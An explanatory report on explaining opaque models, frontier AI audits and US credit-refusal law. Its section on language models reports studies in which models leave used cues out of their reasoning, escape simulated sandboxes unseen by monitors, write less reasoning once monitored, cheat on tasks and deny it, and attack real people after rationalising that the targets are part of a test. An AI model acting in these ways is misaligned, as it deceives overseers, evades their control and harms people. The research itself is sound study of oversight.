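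A lawsuit can cover the questions that METR agreed to leave out. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The state still has to prove this, but in a civil case it can demand internal documents and question employees under oath, and OpenAI can't limit the case to seven agreed questions. However, a lawsuit starts only after something has gone wrong, and it is slow, while METR published its findings within seven weeks of the attack.

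### How much access is enough

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access was insufficient for rigorous audits. At the time, outside evaluators could usually do little more than send a model questions. Developers objected that deeper access would endanger their secrets. Casper and colleagues replied that companies could manage the risk with technical, physical and legal safeguards, such as having auditors work on site and sign confidentiality agreements.

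In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, and compared them with the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison makes the arrangement look stronger than it is, because Anthropic can send METR's employees home, while a bank can't do that to its examiners. Syzov (2026), a Ukrainian news report, says that Anthropic gave up any veto over what METR publishes and can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance, such as customer data and model architectures. METR may comment publicly on whether a redaction is justified. These terms restrict Anthropic more than those of the acceleration assessment, which began in August and allowed it to redact anything non-public.

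A good review requires more than access. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, says that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter. METR's two reviews support her point about repeatability. METR's best evidence at Anthropic came from records and interviews, which Casper and colleagues would call outside-the-box access, and hardly anyone else can repeat that work.

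The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that promotes audits of frontier developers, wants auditors to state how much confidence their audits justify. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, it proposed four AI Assurance Levels, ranging from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Readers could use the levels to distinguish a six-day visit from a permanent inspection without studying the terms of each.

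The levels would also make it harder for a company to describe any outside contact as an independent audit, as Pymetrics did with a study it had funded. But they grade only how thorough an audit was, and a company might advertise a high level as a safety rating. Even if an auditor working at the highest level accurately reported that a model was dangerous, the company could still release it unless a law or a regulator prevented the release.

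## Laboratory tests of explanations for opaque models

METR could estimate how fast Anthropic's models were improving without knowing how they worked, but a company that must give reasons for a decision needs to know how the decision was made. If a neural network made it, the company has to use separate software to produce the reasons, and researchers have tested for about ten years whether those reasons are true. The software has helped developers find faults in their own models, but it is much less reliable when the company using it would prefer a particular answer.

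### Why a neural network has no list of reasons

Some scoring systems produce reasons automatically. If a lender adds or subtracts fixed points for each item in an application, a clerk can see which items lowered the applicant's score the most.

A neural network consists of many small units that pass numbers to one another. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results, and typically passes on a number only if the total is high enough. Suppose one unit in a credit model subtracts half of a person's income from her debt, passes on the result if it is above zero, and outputs zero otherwise. If she earns $40,000 and owes $10,000, the result is negative, so the unit outputs zero, and another $1,000 of debt doesn't change that. If she owes $30,000 instead, the unit outputs 10,000, and another $1,000 of debt raises the output to 11,000.

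How much debt matters to this unit depends on the person's income. A large network has millions or billions of weights, and the effect of each input depends on many other inputs. The weights specify exactly how the network calculates a score, but they contain no list of reasons for it.

### LIME: a simple model around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed to explain one decision at a time. Their method, LIME, works with any model because it needs only the model's answers:

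1. It makes many altered versions of the case, for example by deleting words from a text.
2. It runs the model on each version.
3. It gives more weight to the versions closest to the original.
4. It fits a simple formula to the model's answers, using only a few features. The features with the largest weights are the explanation.

The formula has to match the model only near the case being explained. A feature that matters a lot for one applicant may hardly matter for most others.

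Ribeiro and colleagues showed how LIME can help a developer. They trained a model to tell whether messages came from an online discussion group about Christianity or one about atheism, and it was right 94% of the time on messages it had not seen. LIME showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. Despite its high accuracy in testing, the model would fail on ordinary text. In their experiments, non-experts who saw LIME's explanations could pick which of two models would work better in the real world, and could improve a bad model by removing misleading words.

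These tests favored the method in that everyone involved wanted to find the fault. They could also check the explanation by removing the words and retesting the model.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a faithful explanation may not exist if the model behaves irregularly even close to the case being explained. They suggested estimating how well the simple formula matches the model and showing users the result. A borrower could use that estimate to judge how far to trust the reasons in her letter.

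Somebody also has to decide how close the altered versions must be to the original. Take the unit described above and a person who earns $40,000 and owes $19,000. If LIME varies her debt by up to $500, the unit always outputs zero, and debt seems irrelevant. If LIME varies it by up to $5,000, some versions pass the $20,000 threshold, and debt seems to matter. Both results accurately describe the model within the chosen range. LIME also picks its altered versions at random, so two runs can produce different explanations. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) showed that fitting the explanation adds its own uncertainties, which a user who sees only the final list would miss.

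### SHAP: an average over every order

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) took a different approach, based on game theory. Their method, SHAP, uses the Shapley value, a way of dividing a group's winnings among its members, to divide a model's score among the features that produced it.

SHAP starts from the model's average score for a comparison group, before it uses any information about the applicant. It then adds her features one at a time and notes how much each one changes the score. Because the change depends on which features came earlier, SHAP averages it over every possible order. The contribution of feature *i* is

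φ*ᵢ* = the sum, over every set *S* of other features, of [|*S*|! × (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *M*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

Here *M* is the number of features, |*S*| is the number of features in *S*, and *v*(*S*) is the model's score with the features in *S* set to the applicant's real values, averaged over the values of the other features. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

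Suppose a model uses only income and debt, and it gives an applicant a risk score of 0.7, while the comparison group averages 0.2. With only her income, the score is 0.3, and with only her debt, it is 0.4. Income therefore adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second (0.7 − 0.4), an average of 0.2. Debt adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second (0.7 − 0.3), an average of 0.3. Together they account for the whole gap between 0.2 and 0.7, with debt contributing more.

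The second row of the table repeats the calculation with a different comparison group.

| Comparison group | Neither feature | Income only | Debt only | Both | Income's contribution | Debt's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 | **0.3** |
| B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.7 | **0.225** | 0.075 |

Income is now the main reason, by a factor of three, although the applicant, the model and her score haven't changed. Group A might be the people the lender approved, and group B everyone who applied. Both calculations are correct, because explaining why her risk is higher than that of approved borrowers is different from explaining why it is higher than the average applicant's. But if a law requires only "the main reason", the lender can choose which comparison to use.

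Lundberg and Lee proved that only the Shapley formula meets three conditions for dividing a model's score among its features. The contributions must add up to the score, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's contribution must not shrink if the model changes to give that feature a larger effect. The proof applies after someone has decided how to treat missing features, so it can't show which comparison group is right.

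The calculation also becomes very large. With 20 features there are more than two quintillion possible orders, and even grouping them into sets leaves about a million combinations, so the software uses only a sample. To save more time, it often assumes that features are independent, which can produce impossible applicants, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years of work experience.

### Explanations that hide discrimination

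LIME and SHAP run the model on artificial cases, many of which don't resemble any real person. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed that a dishonest company could exploit this. They built models that discriminated on real records but not on the artificial ones. The explanations then pointed to harmless features.

Researchers built those models to fool the software, so the experiment doesn't show how often companies do this. Still, it means that an explanation that doesn't mention race or sex isn't proof that the model ignores them. An auditor with access to the model can get better evidence by changing those details in realistic applications and seeing whether the decisions change.

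*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) reviews later research showing that companies can manipulate other kinds of explanation and can develop a model so that its explanations always look harmless. It also cites a 2024 proof that outsiders have trouble auditing explanations afterwards. Someone who collected the letters a lender had sent might find no two customers similar enough to check one explanation against another.

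### Honest methods that disagree

A company can get a convenient explanation without cheating. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues compared popular explanation methods on the same models and found that they often disagreed about which features mattered most. Data scientists who faced these disagreements tended to settle them with rules of thumb, such as trusting the method they knew best.

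Some disagreement between explanation methods is harmless. LIME estimates how the score responds to small changes around a case, while SHAP explains how the score differs from an average, so both can be right. The disagreement becomes a problem in a letter to a rejected applicant, which has room for only a few reasons and seldom describes the method that produced them.

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) explain why this matters for the law in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. A developer debugging a model wants to know the truth about it, but a lender explaining a refusal has interests opposed to the borrower's, because an accurate reason might help her sue. The lender also chooses the model, the explanation method and its settings, and the comparison group. If several explanations are defensible, the lender can pick the one safest for itself,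 and the borrower can't show that it is wrong because there is no agreed right answer to compare it with.

This argument is strongest against laws that leave the method open. If a regulator specified the method and the comparison group, the rule would determine whether the lender in the example above had to report debt or income. That would remove much of the lender's discretion, but it would not solve the problem Slack and colleagues found. The regulator would also have to choose a group that suits the purpose of the explanation. Comparing an applicant with approved borrowers might help her improve her chances, while comparing her with rejected applicants who had similar finances might help her detect unequal treatment.

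Leonelli (2026) objects more broadly in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that a person who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation built by separate software, and may win the argument without changing the decision. Leonelli also argues that nearly identical cases can get very different explanations, and that better methods can't fix this. This second argument goes too far, because a model's behavior sometimes changes sharply between similar cases, and a faithful explanation should then change too.

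### What the impossibility results prove

Several researchers have tried to prove mathematically that these methods must fail. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues studied methods whose contributions add up to the model's score, including SHAP. They proved that for fairly flexible models, someone who uses the contributions to predict how the model will respond to a change in its input can do no better than guess.

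A model that uses only debt shows how this can happen. Suppose its average risk score is 0.2 and it gives a score of 0.7 to a woman who owes $30,000. Debt's contribution must be the difference, 0.5, whatever the model does at other amounts. At $29,000 her score might be 0.6 or 0.8. She knows that debt is the reason for her score but not whether paying off $1,000 would lower it.

A simple solution is to run the model again with a debt of $29,000. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what the user wants to know and then testing the model on that question directly. Their proof therefore weakens the case for lists of important features, but it is encouraging for auditors, because many such tests need only black-box access. An applicant could also benefit if the company let her test changes to her application.

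*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) proves that any explanation significantly simpler than the model it explains must be wrong on at least one input, whatever method produced it. Rao measures a model's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that reproduces all its answers, and treats an explanation as a shorter program that tries to do the same. If the explanation matched the model on every input, it would be shorter than the shortest program for the model, which is impossible. This is a formal version of Rudin's argument that a perfect explanation could replace the model.

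Any amount of error that a law tolerates therefore sets a minimum length for the explanation. A law that requires a shorter explanation with no more error is impossible to comply with. Rao concludes that regulators can't have unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people understand, and negligible error all at once. He recommends that regulators state how simple and how accurate an explanation must be for each purpose.

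The proof is sound but shows less than Rao's conclusion suggests. It guarantees an error on at least one input, but customers might never submit that input. A network with a billion weights may be doing something fairly simple, and no one can calculate the shortest program for an arbitrary model, so a company can't use the theorem to show that its own model is too complex to explain.

Rao also overstates a stronger result, claiming that when a model's yes-or-no answers are completely random, nearly any shorter explanation must be wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. But a program that stored the right answers for 90% of inputs and guessed the rest would be shorter than the model and wrong on only about 5%.

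The theorem concerns explanations that stand in for the whole model. An explanation such as "With $1,000 less debt, you would have qualified" describes one fact about one case, so it can be short and exactly true however complex the model is. The EU's AI Act, which Rao suggests may contain a contradiction, requires enough transparency for users to interpret a high-risk system's output, but not a simple program that reproduces every answer.

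Rao shows that an explanation can be much simpler if it only has to match the model near one case. But one of the explanations in that proof assigns the applicant's own score to everyone sufficiently like her. It is accurate within the permitted error but gives no reason for the score, so explanations can't be judged by accuracy alone.

Günther and colleagues instead ask whether an explanation teaches people anything they couldn't have worked out from the decision. They start with every model the company might be using, given what is publicly known. The decision rules out some of those models, and the explanation may rule out more. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model might treat other cases.

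They proved that many common explanations fail this test if the model can be arbitrarily complex. A borrower who learns that she would have qualified with $1,000 less debt can't tell whether she would have qualified with $1,100 less, because the model's decision might change between the two amounts. SHAP is informative for decision trees, which reach a result through a series of yes-or-no questions, if their depth is limited, but not if they can be arbitrarily deep. For complex models, no finite number of explanations solves the problem.

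These proofs allow for very erratic models, and a lender's real model is probably more regular. But the borrower can't know that unless the lender shows it. Günther and colleagues suggest adding information about how stable the model or the explanation is. For example, a lender might guarantee that lower debt never worsens a score. The borrower could then infer that $1,100 less debt would also have been enough, and an auditor could check the guarantee.

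### Language models that explain themselves

A language model can give reasons for its answers in plain English. Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Both are easier to read than a table of SHAP values, but a reader still has to know whether they are faithful.

Researchers can test whether a model's explanation reflects how it reached its answer by adding a cue to the prompt that shouldn't affect the answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues arranged the multiple-choice examples in a prompt so that the correct answer was always option A. Models then tended to choose A on new questions and wrote plausible arguments for it without mentioning the pattern. Anthropic researchers ran a similar test on newer models in 2025, adding hints to questions. When the models used a hint, they usually didn't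 mention it in their written reasoning.

Such tests can prove that an explanation omitted a cause, but not that it is complete, and they rely on staged situations. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) still recommended reading models' reasoning for signs of intent to misbehave. They considered this method promising but imperfect, and warned that developers' decisions could make it less useful.

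That now seems to be happening. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) summarizes tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines frontier models before release. The accompanying technical report is *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). In May, AISI's *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how oversight was likely to weaken. By December, some of the properties AISI tracked were weakening faster than it had expected.

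One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing out any steps. According to ifeng Tech (2026), a Chinese news site, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model solved problems that would take about six. A model that can do this much unwritten work could also decide on a job applicant before writing any of its reasons. Those reasons might still be correct, but a reader could no longer assume that the model needed them to reach its decision.

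AISI also told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, though they struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures on how often models leave things out without being told to.

An overseer who stops trusting a model's written reasoning can watch its actions instead, but this has become harder too. AISI asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a model can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version without its usual safeguards, and it refused to try in 64% of its runs. If it refused equally often in every sandbox, it escaped unnoticed from the weakest one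 in about 16% of runs. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

Monitoring may also change the reasoning that models write. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning after learning that they were being monitored, ifeng Tech reports. A company that publishes or reviews its model's reasoning could therefore make that reasoning less complete.

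Asking a model for its reasons afterwards is no more dependable. AISI tested five frontier models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

In another case, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people during an AISI test in July 2026. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often used invalid arguments to conclude that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar results. An investigator who accepted Mythos 5's written justification would have concluded that it had made an honest mistake.

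These models were doing mathematics and hacking tasks, so the results don't show how often a model that screens job applications gives false reasons. But an employer can test that directly. If a model writes that it rejected an applicant for lack of experience, the employer can add five years of experience and run the application again. The employer should repeat the test many times, because a language model may give different answers to the same question.

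### The price of a model that people can read

Rudin's alternative, an interpretable model, avoids most of the problems above, but the choice of comparison group can still matter. Even for a formula that adds up weighted features, Lundberg and Lee calculate each feature's contribution from the difference between the applicant's value and the average, so the main reason for a decision can depend on which group's average is used. However, a reader who has the formula can redo the calculation with any group.

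The main objection to simple models is that they may make more mistakes. Lundberg and Lee write that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large modern datasets, but they state this as background and do not test it. Rudin's strongest counterexample is the three-rule model that predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS. This is evidence against COMPAS in particular, but rearrest is hard to predict, so the result may be weak evidence about problems where a complex model can find more patterns in the data.

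*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Caruana and colleagues, describes readable models that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia as accurately as the best opaque ones. Their readable form exposed a dangerous error in what the data suggested, which was that asthma lowered the risk, apparently because hospitals had treated asthma patients more intensively. Doctors can remove such a rule if they can see it, but in an opaque model it could go unnoticed and lead hospitals to send high-risk patients home.

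A small accuracy advantage in a laboratory test may also disappear in use. Ribeiro and colleagues' religion classifier scored 94% because of patterns that would not occur elsewhere, and they give an example in which the model with the higher test score was much worse. A fair estimate of how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model would compare both kinds of model on data from the place where the company will use them. Rudin's milder proposal, a duty to report how accurate the interpretable alternative is, would produce such comparisons if the law also specified which data to use.

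Interpretable models help much less with free text or, as Rudin grants, with photographs. Leonelli argues that nobody can replace a language model with a decision tree, and proposes using a separate, readable model to make the decision. In a benefits office, a language model would extract facts such as income and residency from an application, and a network of explicit probabilities approved by experts would calculate eligibility. An applicant could then challenge a particular fact or rule.

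The design shrinks the opaque part of the process but doesn't eliminate it. If the language model misreads a letter about someone's income, the readable part will reason correctly from a false fact. Leonelli calls this translation step the most technically uncertain part of the proposal, which still needs a working test. The design would at least give the applicant a list of the extracted facts, so she could check that her income is right without understanding either model.

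### Looking inside the model

Some researchers study the network's internal calculations. They try to identify patterns of activity that correspond to recognizable concepts, then strengthen or suppress a pattern to see whether the output changes. This gives better evidence of what caused an output than the model's own account does, because the researchers change the calculation directly.

An experiment at Anthropic suggests that access to a model's weights and training data could help auditors. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The team that failed was the only one without that access. Four teams make a small sample, and the successful teams also searched the training data, so the result doesn't show that analyzing the model's internals was enough alone.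 Goyal and colleagues' detectors spotted false answers to auditors much better with internal access than without, but they were also far from perfect.

These methods can give an auditor leads to test and a way to check a model's stated reasons. They can't yet produce a complete and reliable list of the reasons for one person's rejection. AISI says no other method can fully replace readable reasoning. These methods also require the deep access that Casper and colleagues want auditors to have, and a rejected applicant won't have that access.

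## Reasons for credit refusal in the United States

Since the 1970s, long before any lender used a neural network, US lenders have had to tell people why they were refused credit. They do this in a letter called an adverse action notice. Researchers have tested software that lenders can use to identify the reasons, but they know much less about whether the letters help the people who receive them.

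### Two laws, two sets of reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a 1974 law against discrimination in lending, requires lenders to give their principal reasons for an adverse action, such as refusing an application, cutting a credit limit or closing an account. Regulation B, which implements ECOA, requires the reasons to be specific and to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) covers decisions that rely on information from a credit bureau or a similar company.

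| | ECOA | FCRA |
|---|---|---|
| Who must send a notice | Lenders | Anyone who uses the information against a consumer, including employers, landlords and insurers |
| What the reasons explain | The lender's decision | The consumer's credit score, if the decision used one |
| Number of reasons | No fixed limit, but regulators discourage more than four | Generally up to four, or five if one is the number of credit inquiries |

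The reasons for a refusal under ECOA can differ from the key factors in a credit score under FCRA. Suppose a bank requires an income of $40,000 and refuses a woman who earns $35,000. The bank also looked at her credit score, which is good but would be higher if she owed less on her cards. Her card balances are a key factor under FCRA, but the reason for the refusal under ECOA is her income. If the bank told her only about the balances, she might pay off her cards and get refused again. A list of FCRA factors therefore doesn't satisfy ECOA under the official commentary to Regulation B.

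Regulators discourage listing more than four reasons because they doubt that a longer list would help an applicant. But even a short list can leave out what she needs, because a lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, or whether her figure was too high or too low. If the letter lists "length of residence", one of the sample reasons in Regulation B, she doesn't learn how long she would have had to live at her address.

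The commentary also lets the lender choose whether to compare the applicant with people who scored at or just above the passing mark or with the average of all applicants. A similar choice changed the main reason in the earlier example with income and debt. A lender may use another method if the results are "substantially similar", but that condition is hard to apply when the two approved methods can give different results.

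### How hundreds of inputs become four phrases

A lender first works out which inputs to its model hurt the applicant most. It then translates them into reason codes, standard phrases such as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), a study by the nonprofit FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford, explains that a machine learning model may treat mortgage payments that were 30, 60 and 90 days late as three separate inputs, and the lender may report all three as "mortgage delinquency".

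A broad phrase such as "mortgage delinquency" is easier to read and may describe the applicant's situation better than any single input, but it can also make errors harder to find. If a credit bureau has wrongly recorded one payment as 90 days late, the borrower can't tell from that phrase which entry to check. Lenders also have reasons to like broad phrases, since the government's sample wording seems legally safer and reveals less to competitors.

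The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, tried to limit this practice. In a circular released in September 2023, it wrote that a lender can't just tick the closest phrase on the sample form (CFPB, 2024). If a model refuses someone because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where he shops, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender might have to name the type of store. The second example had a precedent in 2008, when the Federal Trade Commission accused the lender CompuCredit of limiting credit lines based partly on whether customers shopped at places such as pawn shops and nightclubs.

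### Can software find the right inputs?

Blattner and colleagues tested the first step, which is finding the inputs that hurt the applicant. They built four models to predict credit card defaults from credit bureau records. A logistic regression (a formula that weights each input) and a small neural network used 44 inputs. A large neural network and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, used 652.

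The researchers then took a random sample of 3,000 people whom the XGBoost model rated more than 10% likely to default, and treated them as refused. Five companies that sell explanation software named four inputs behind each refusal. The researchers did the same with four versions of the open-source tools LIME and SHAP.

The complex models were more accurate, scoring 0.87 and 0.86 compared with 0.82 and 0.80 for the simple ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This is weak evidence against Rudin's view that opaque models have no real advantage on structured records, because the study did not set out to test interpretable models. One company did design a more interpretable model, with only 20 inputs. The published scores don't identify it, but no company's model scored below 0.84, so it was at most about 0.03 worse than the best.

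To check the four inputs, the researchers looked for each applicant's closest match, another applicant with nearly the same values for those inputs. If the inputs explain the refusal, the model should refuse the match too. In a second test, they changed the four inputs, in the applicant's favor where possible, and checked whether the model would approve her. The table compares the tools' results with those for four inputs picked at random.

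| Source of the four inputs | Matches approved, complex models | Matches approved, logistic regression | Applicants approved after changes, complex models | Applicants approved after changes, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, ranked by harm to the applicant | 4% | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 18% | 3% | 16% |
| Random | 33% | 27% | 2% | 2% |

A good tool should have low figures in the first two columns and high figures in the last two. SHAP did well on the complex models, where LIME was only slightly better than chance. But LIME beat SHAP in the second test on the logistic regression, so a lender can't assume a tool that works on a simple model will work on a complex one.

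The results also depend on how a lender uses SHAP. Two of the six SHAP tools ranked inputs by the size of their effect in either direction, so they could list something that had helped an applicant as a reason for refusing her. On the complex models, these two tools' matches were approved 15% to 24% of the time, compared with 6% or less for the tools that ranked inputs by how much they hurt the applicant. A regulator who knew only that a lender used SHAP would not know which results to expect.

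These tests can't show that any list of reasons was correct, because nobody knew the true reasons. An input might do well in the first test only because it tends to accompany the real cause, as high card balances may often accompany late mortgage payments. The researchers partly addressed this by also changing the inputs most closely correlated with the ones each tool had named. For the better SHAP tools, changing the named inputs always lowered the predicted risk more than changing the correlated ones. That makes the named inputs better candidates, but doesn't prove that they were the four most important of 652.

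The tools also gave different results from one another. On the complex models, when two of the better SHAP tools each listed four inputs for the same person, the lists had an average of 1.8 inputs in common. For two LIME tools, the average was 0.3. Blattner and colleagues found more agreement after they grouped related inputs, and conclude that much of the disagreement was about fine detail.

This agreement is only partly reassuring, because very broad groups can make almost any two lists match. When the researchers grouped the logistic regression's inputs only by type of loan, into four categories, the LIME tools agreed on 3.6 of four reasons, compared with 1.1 for the original inputs. The better SHAP tools agreed on 3.2 of the grouped reasons. Two lenders could therefore send an applicant the same reason codes even if their software had identified quite different causes.

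### Accurate reasons may not lead to approval

In the second test, changing the four inputs the best tool identified led to approval for only 15% of applicants on the complex models, though many people would expect to qualify after fixing the problems in the letter. With hundreds of inputs, each one usually has a small effect, and some of these applicants were far from the approval threshold.

Blattner and colleagues also asked the companies to identify a realistic way for each person to qualify within a year. They preferred no more than four changes per person but allowed more. The table gives the averages.

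| Model | Changes proposed per applicant | Applicants the model would then approve | Changes outside the range seen in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8 | 80% | 27% |
| Small neural network | 7 | 66% | 32% |
| XGBoost | 62 | 36% | 25% |
| Large neural network | 137 | 27% | 43% |

The most successful method for XGBoost got 98% of applicants approved but needed an average of 235 changes each. For the large neural network, the most successful method proposed 538 changes and got 73% approved. Nobody could follow such a list, although the work involved is less than the number of changes suggests, because paying off one card changes a borrower's current balance, average balance and several ratios at once. The companies had no data on which inputs move together, so they may have underestimated what one sensible action would achieve. They may also have overestimated it, since a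 borrower might pay off the card with a new personal loan.

The reasons for a refusal often differed from the changes that would lead to approval. For between 25% and 37% of applicants, depending on the model, the two lists had nothing in common, even though the same company supplied both. A long-past default might be the main reason for a refusal, but the applicant can't undo it, so she would have to improve something else. ECOA requires only the reasons, so a lender that gives no advice on how to qualify has not broken the law. Legislators who want applicants to get that advice would have to require it separately.

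### Nobody tested the letters

The study did not cover the stage that matters most to consumers, translating the software's results into reason codes. The companies could not do this because the credit bureau that supplied the data had hidden the names of some inputs, and few of the companies offered that service anyway. A lender could use the best software in the study and still send a vague or misleading letter.

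The models were also less refined than those lenders use, and the sample was of people who applied for cards in 2011 and 2012. Blattner and colleagues did not report separate results for applicants who narrowly missed approval, who could probably benefit most from good advice. Their funders included JPMorgan Chase and a Mastercard foundation center, which have an interest in whether regulators accept complex models, but the study reports many failures.

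In 2023, Blattner and colleagues knew of no other public, independent evaluation of this kind. Public evidence on what consumers do with the letters is even scarcer. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning*, a 2021 review by Hall, Cox and colleagues, some of whom worked for a lender or software vendors, presents the letters as part of a system for challenging decisions that used inaccurate data. That purpose is plausible, but it doesn't establish how many people find an error because of a letter, or how many later get a loan.

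Both gaps would be fairly easy to fill. A regulator could pick refusal letters at random, improve the factors listed in each one, and run the applications through the lender's model again. To measure the effect on consumers, a lender could send more specific reasons to a random half of the people it refuses. A credit bureau could then count how many people in each group disputed an entry in their credit report and how many got credit within a year.

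There is somewhat better evidence that the duty affects lenders before they write any letters. Blattner and colleagues report that many lenders have avoided machine learning, or used it only in limited forms, because they were unsure whether they could understand the models well enough to trust them and comply with the law. This fits the earlier suggestion that the credit rule pushes lenders toward simpler models. But simpler models may not always benefit applicants. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) argues that more accurate models and new data could extend credit to millions of people whom traditional methods assess poorly, and who are disproportionately Black, Hispanic or on low incomes. If so, lenders using more accurate models would have approved some of the applicants who now get a clear reason for refusal.

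### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Lenders must still give reasons for refusing credit, but the federal government has withdrawn its main guidance on how this duty applies to AI. In a May 2022 circular, the CFPB told lenders not to use complex algorithms if this left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, according to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022). The 2023 circular on sample forms built on that guidance. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. They were among 67 documents withdrawn that day while the agency reviewed its guidance, and the withdrawals were not necessarily final, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions*.

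The withdrawal doesn't allow lenders to give inaccurate reasons. The circulars explained how the CFPB read the law and created no duties of their own. ECOA itself requires specific reasons, and the point about not ticking the closest phrase came from Regulation B's commentary. But lenders and applicants lost a clear federal statement that a model's complexity doesn't excuse a lender from giving specific reasons.

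Lenders may also have less reason to fear the CFPB. The agency significantly reduced its enforcement and supervision in the first half of 2026, according to a summary of its report to Congress on the *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)* page of Cooley, a law firm that advises financial companies. State attorneys general, bank regulators and the Federal Trade Commission can still act, and applicants can sue under ECOA themselves.

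A larger change ended Regulation B's recognition of disparate-impact claims, which challenge lending practices over their unequal outcomes. Employers face similar claims under civil rights law. Lenders had been able to defend a challenged practice by showing a legitimate business need, unless a less harmful practice would reasonably meet the same need. The CFPB's new rule, published on April 22, 2026, and effective July 21, states that ECOA does not authorize such claims. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains that lenders still may not treat people differently because of a protected characteristic, or use a neutral factor as a deliberate proxy for one. It does not describe any change to the notice requirement.

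Two lawsuits have challenged the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance, the civil rights group that had settled with Meta in 2019, and other plaintiffs filed the first in May. They argue that the CFPB exceeded its legal authority, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) also names BLDS and SolasAI as plaintiffs. Both firms help lenders test for discrimination and could lose business under the rule, and SolasAI was one of the companies in the FinRegLab study. National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws* reported that the plaintiffs did not ask for an order to stop the rule from taking effect during the case, and that the CFPB lacked the data to quantify many of the rule's costs and benefits. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community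 development groups filed the second suit on October 29, Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) reported.

Banks also follow supervisory guidance on model risk, which federal regulators issued in 2011 and revised in 2026. In the 2011 version, regulators asked banks to check that their models relied on sound relationships in the data and kept working when conditions changed. A bank that does this well may catch a faulty model before using it to refuse anyone. But such guidance is meant to keep banks safe, and it doesn't give refused applicants reasons they could contest.

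### What a notice still protects

A lender can give every refused applicant an accurate reason and still refuse one racial group more often than another. Suppose a lender refuses everyone who has lived at their current address for less than two years, and this excludes 30% of Black applicants and 15% of white applicants. Each refused applicant gets a letter that correctly lists "length of residence". No single letter shows the gap, and outside mortgage lending, lenders generally can't collect applicants' race, as Hall and colleagues point out. Blattner and colleagues had to estimate it from names and locations.

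Before July 2026, someone who managed to show the gap could argue under Regulation B that the lender had to justify its two-year rule. Under the new version, that person has to show that the lender designed or applied the rule to favor or disadvantage a group. The letter still helps an applicant whose address history is wrong, but does little for one who has a correct record and objects to the rule.

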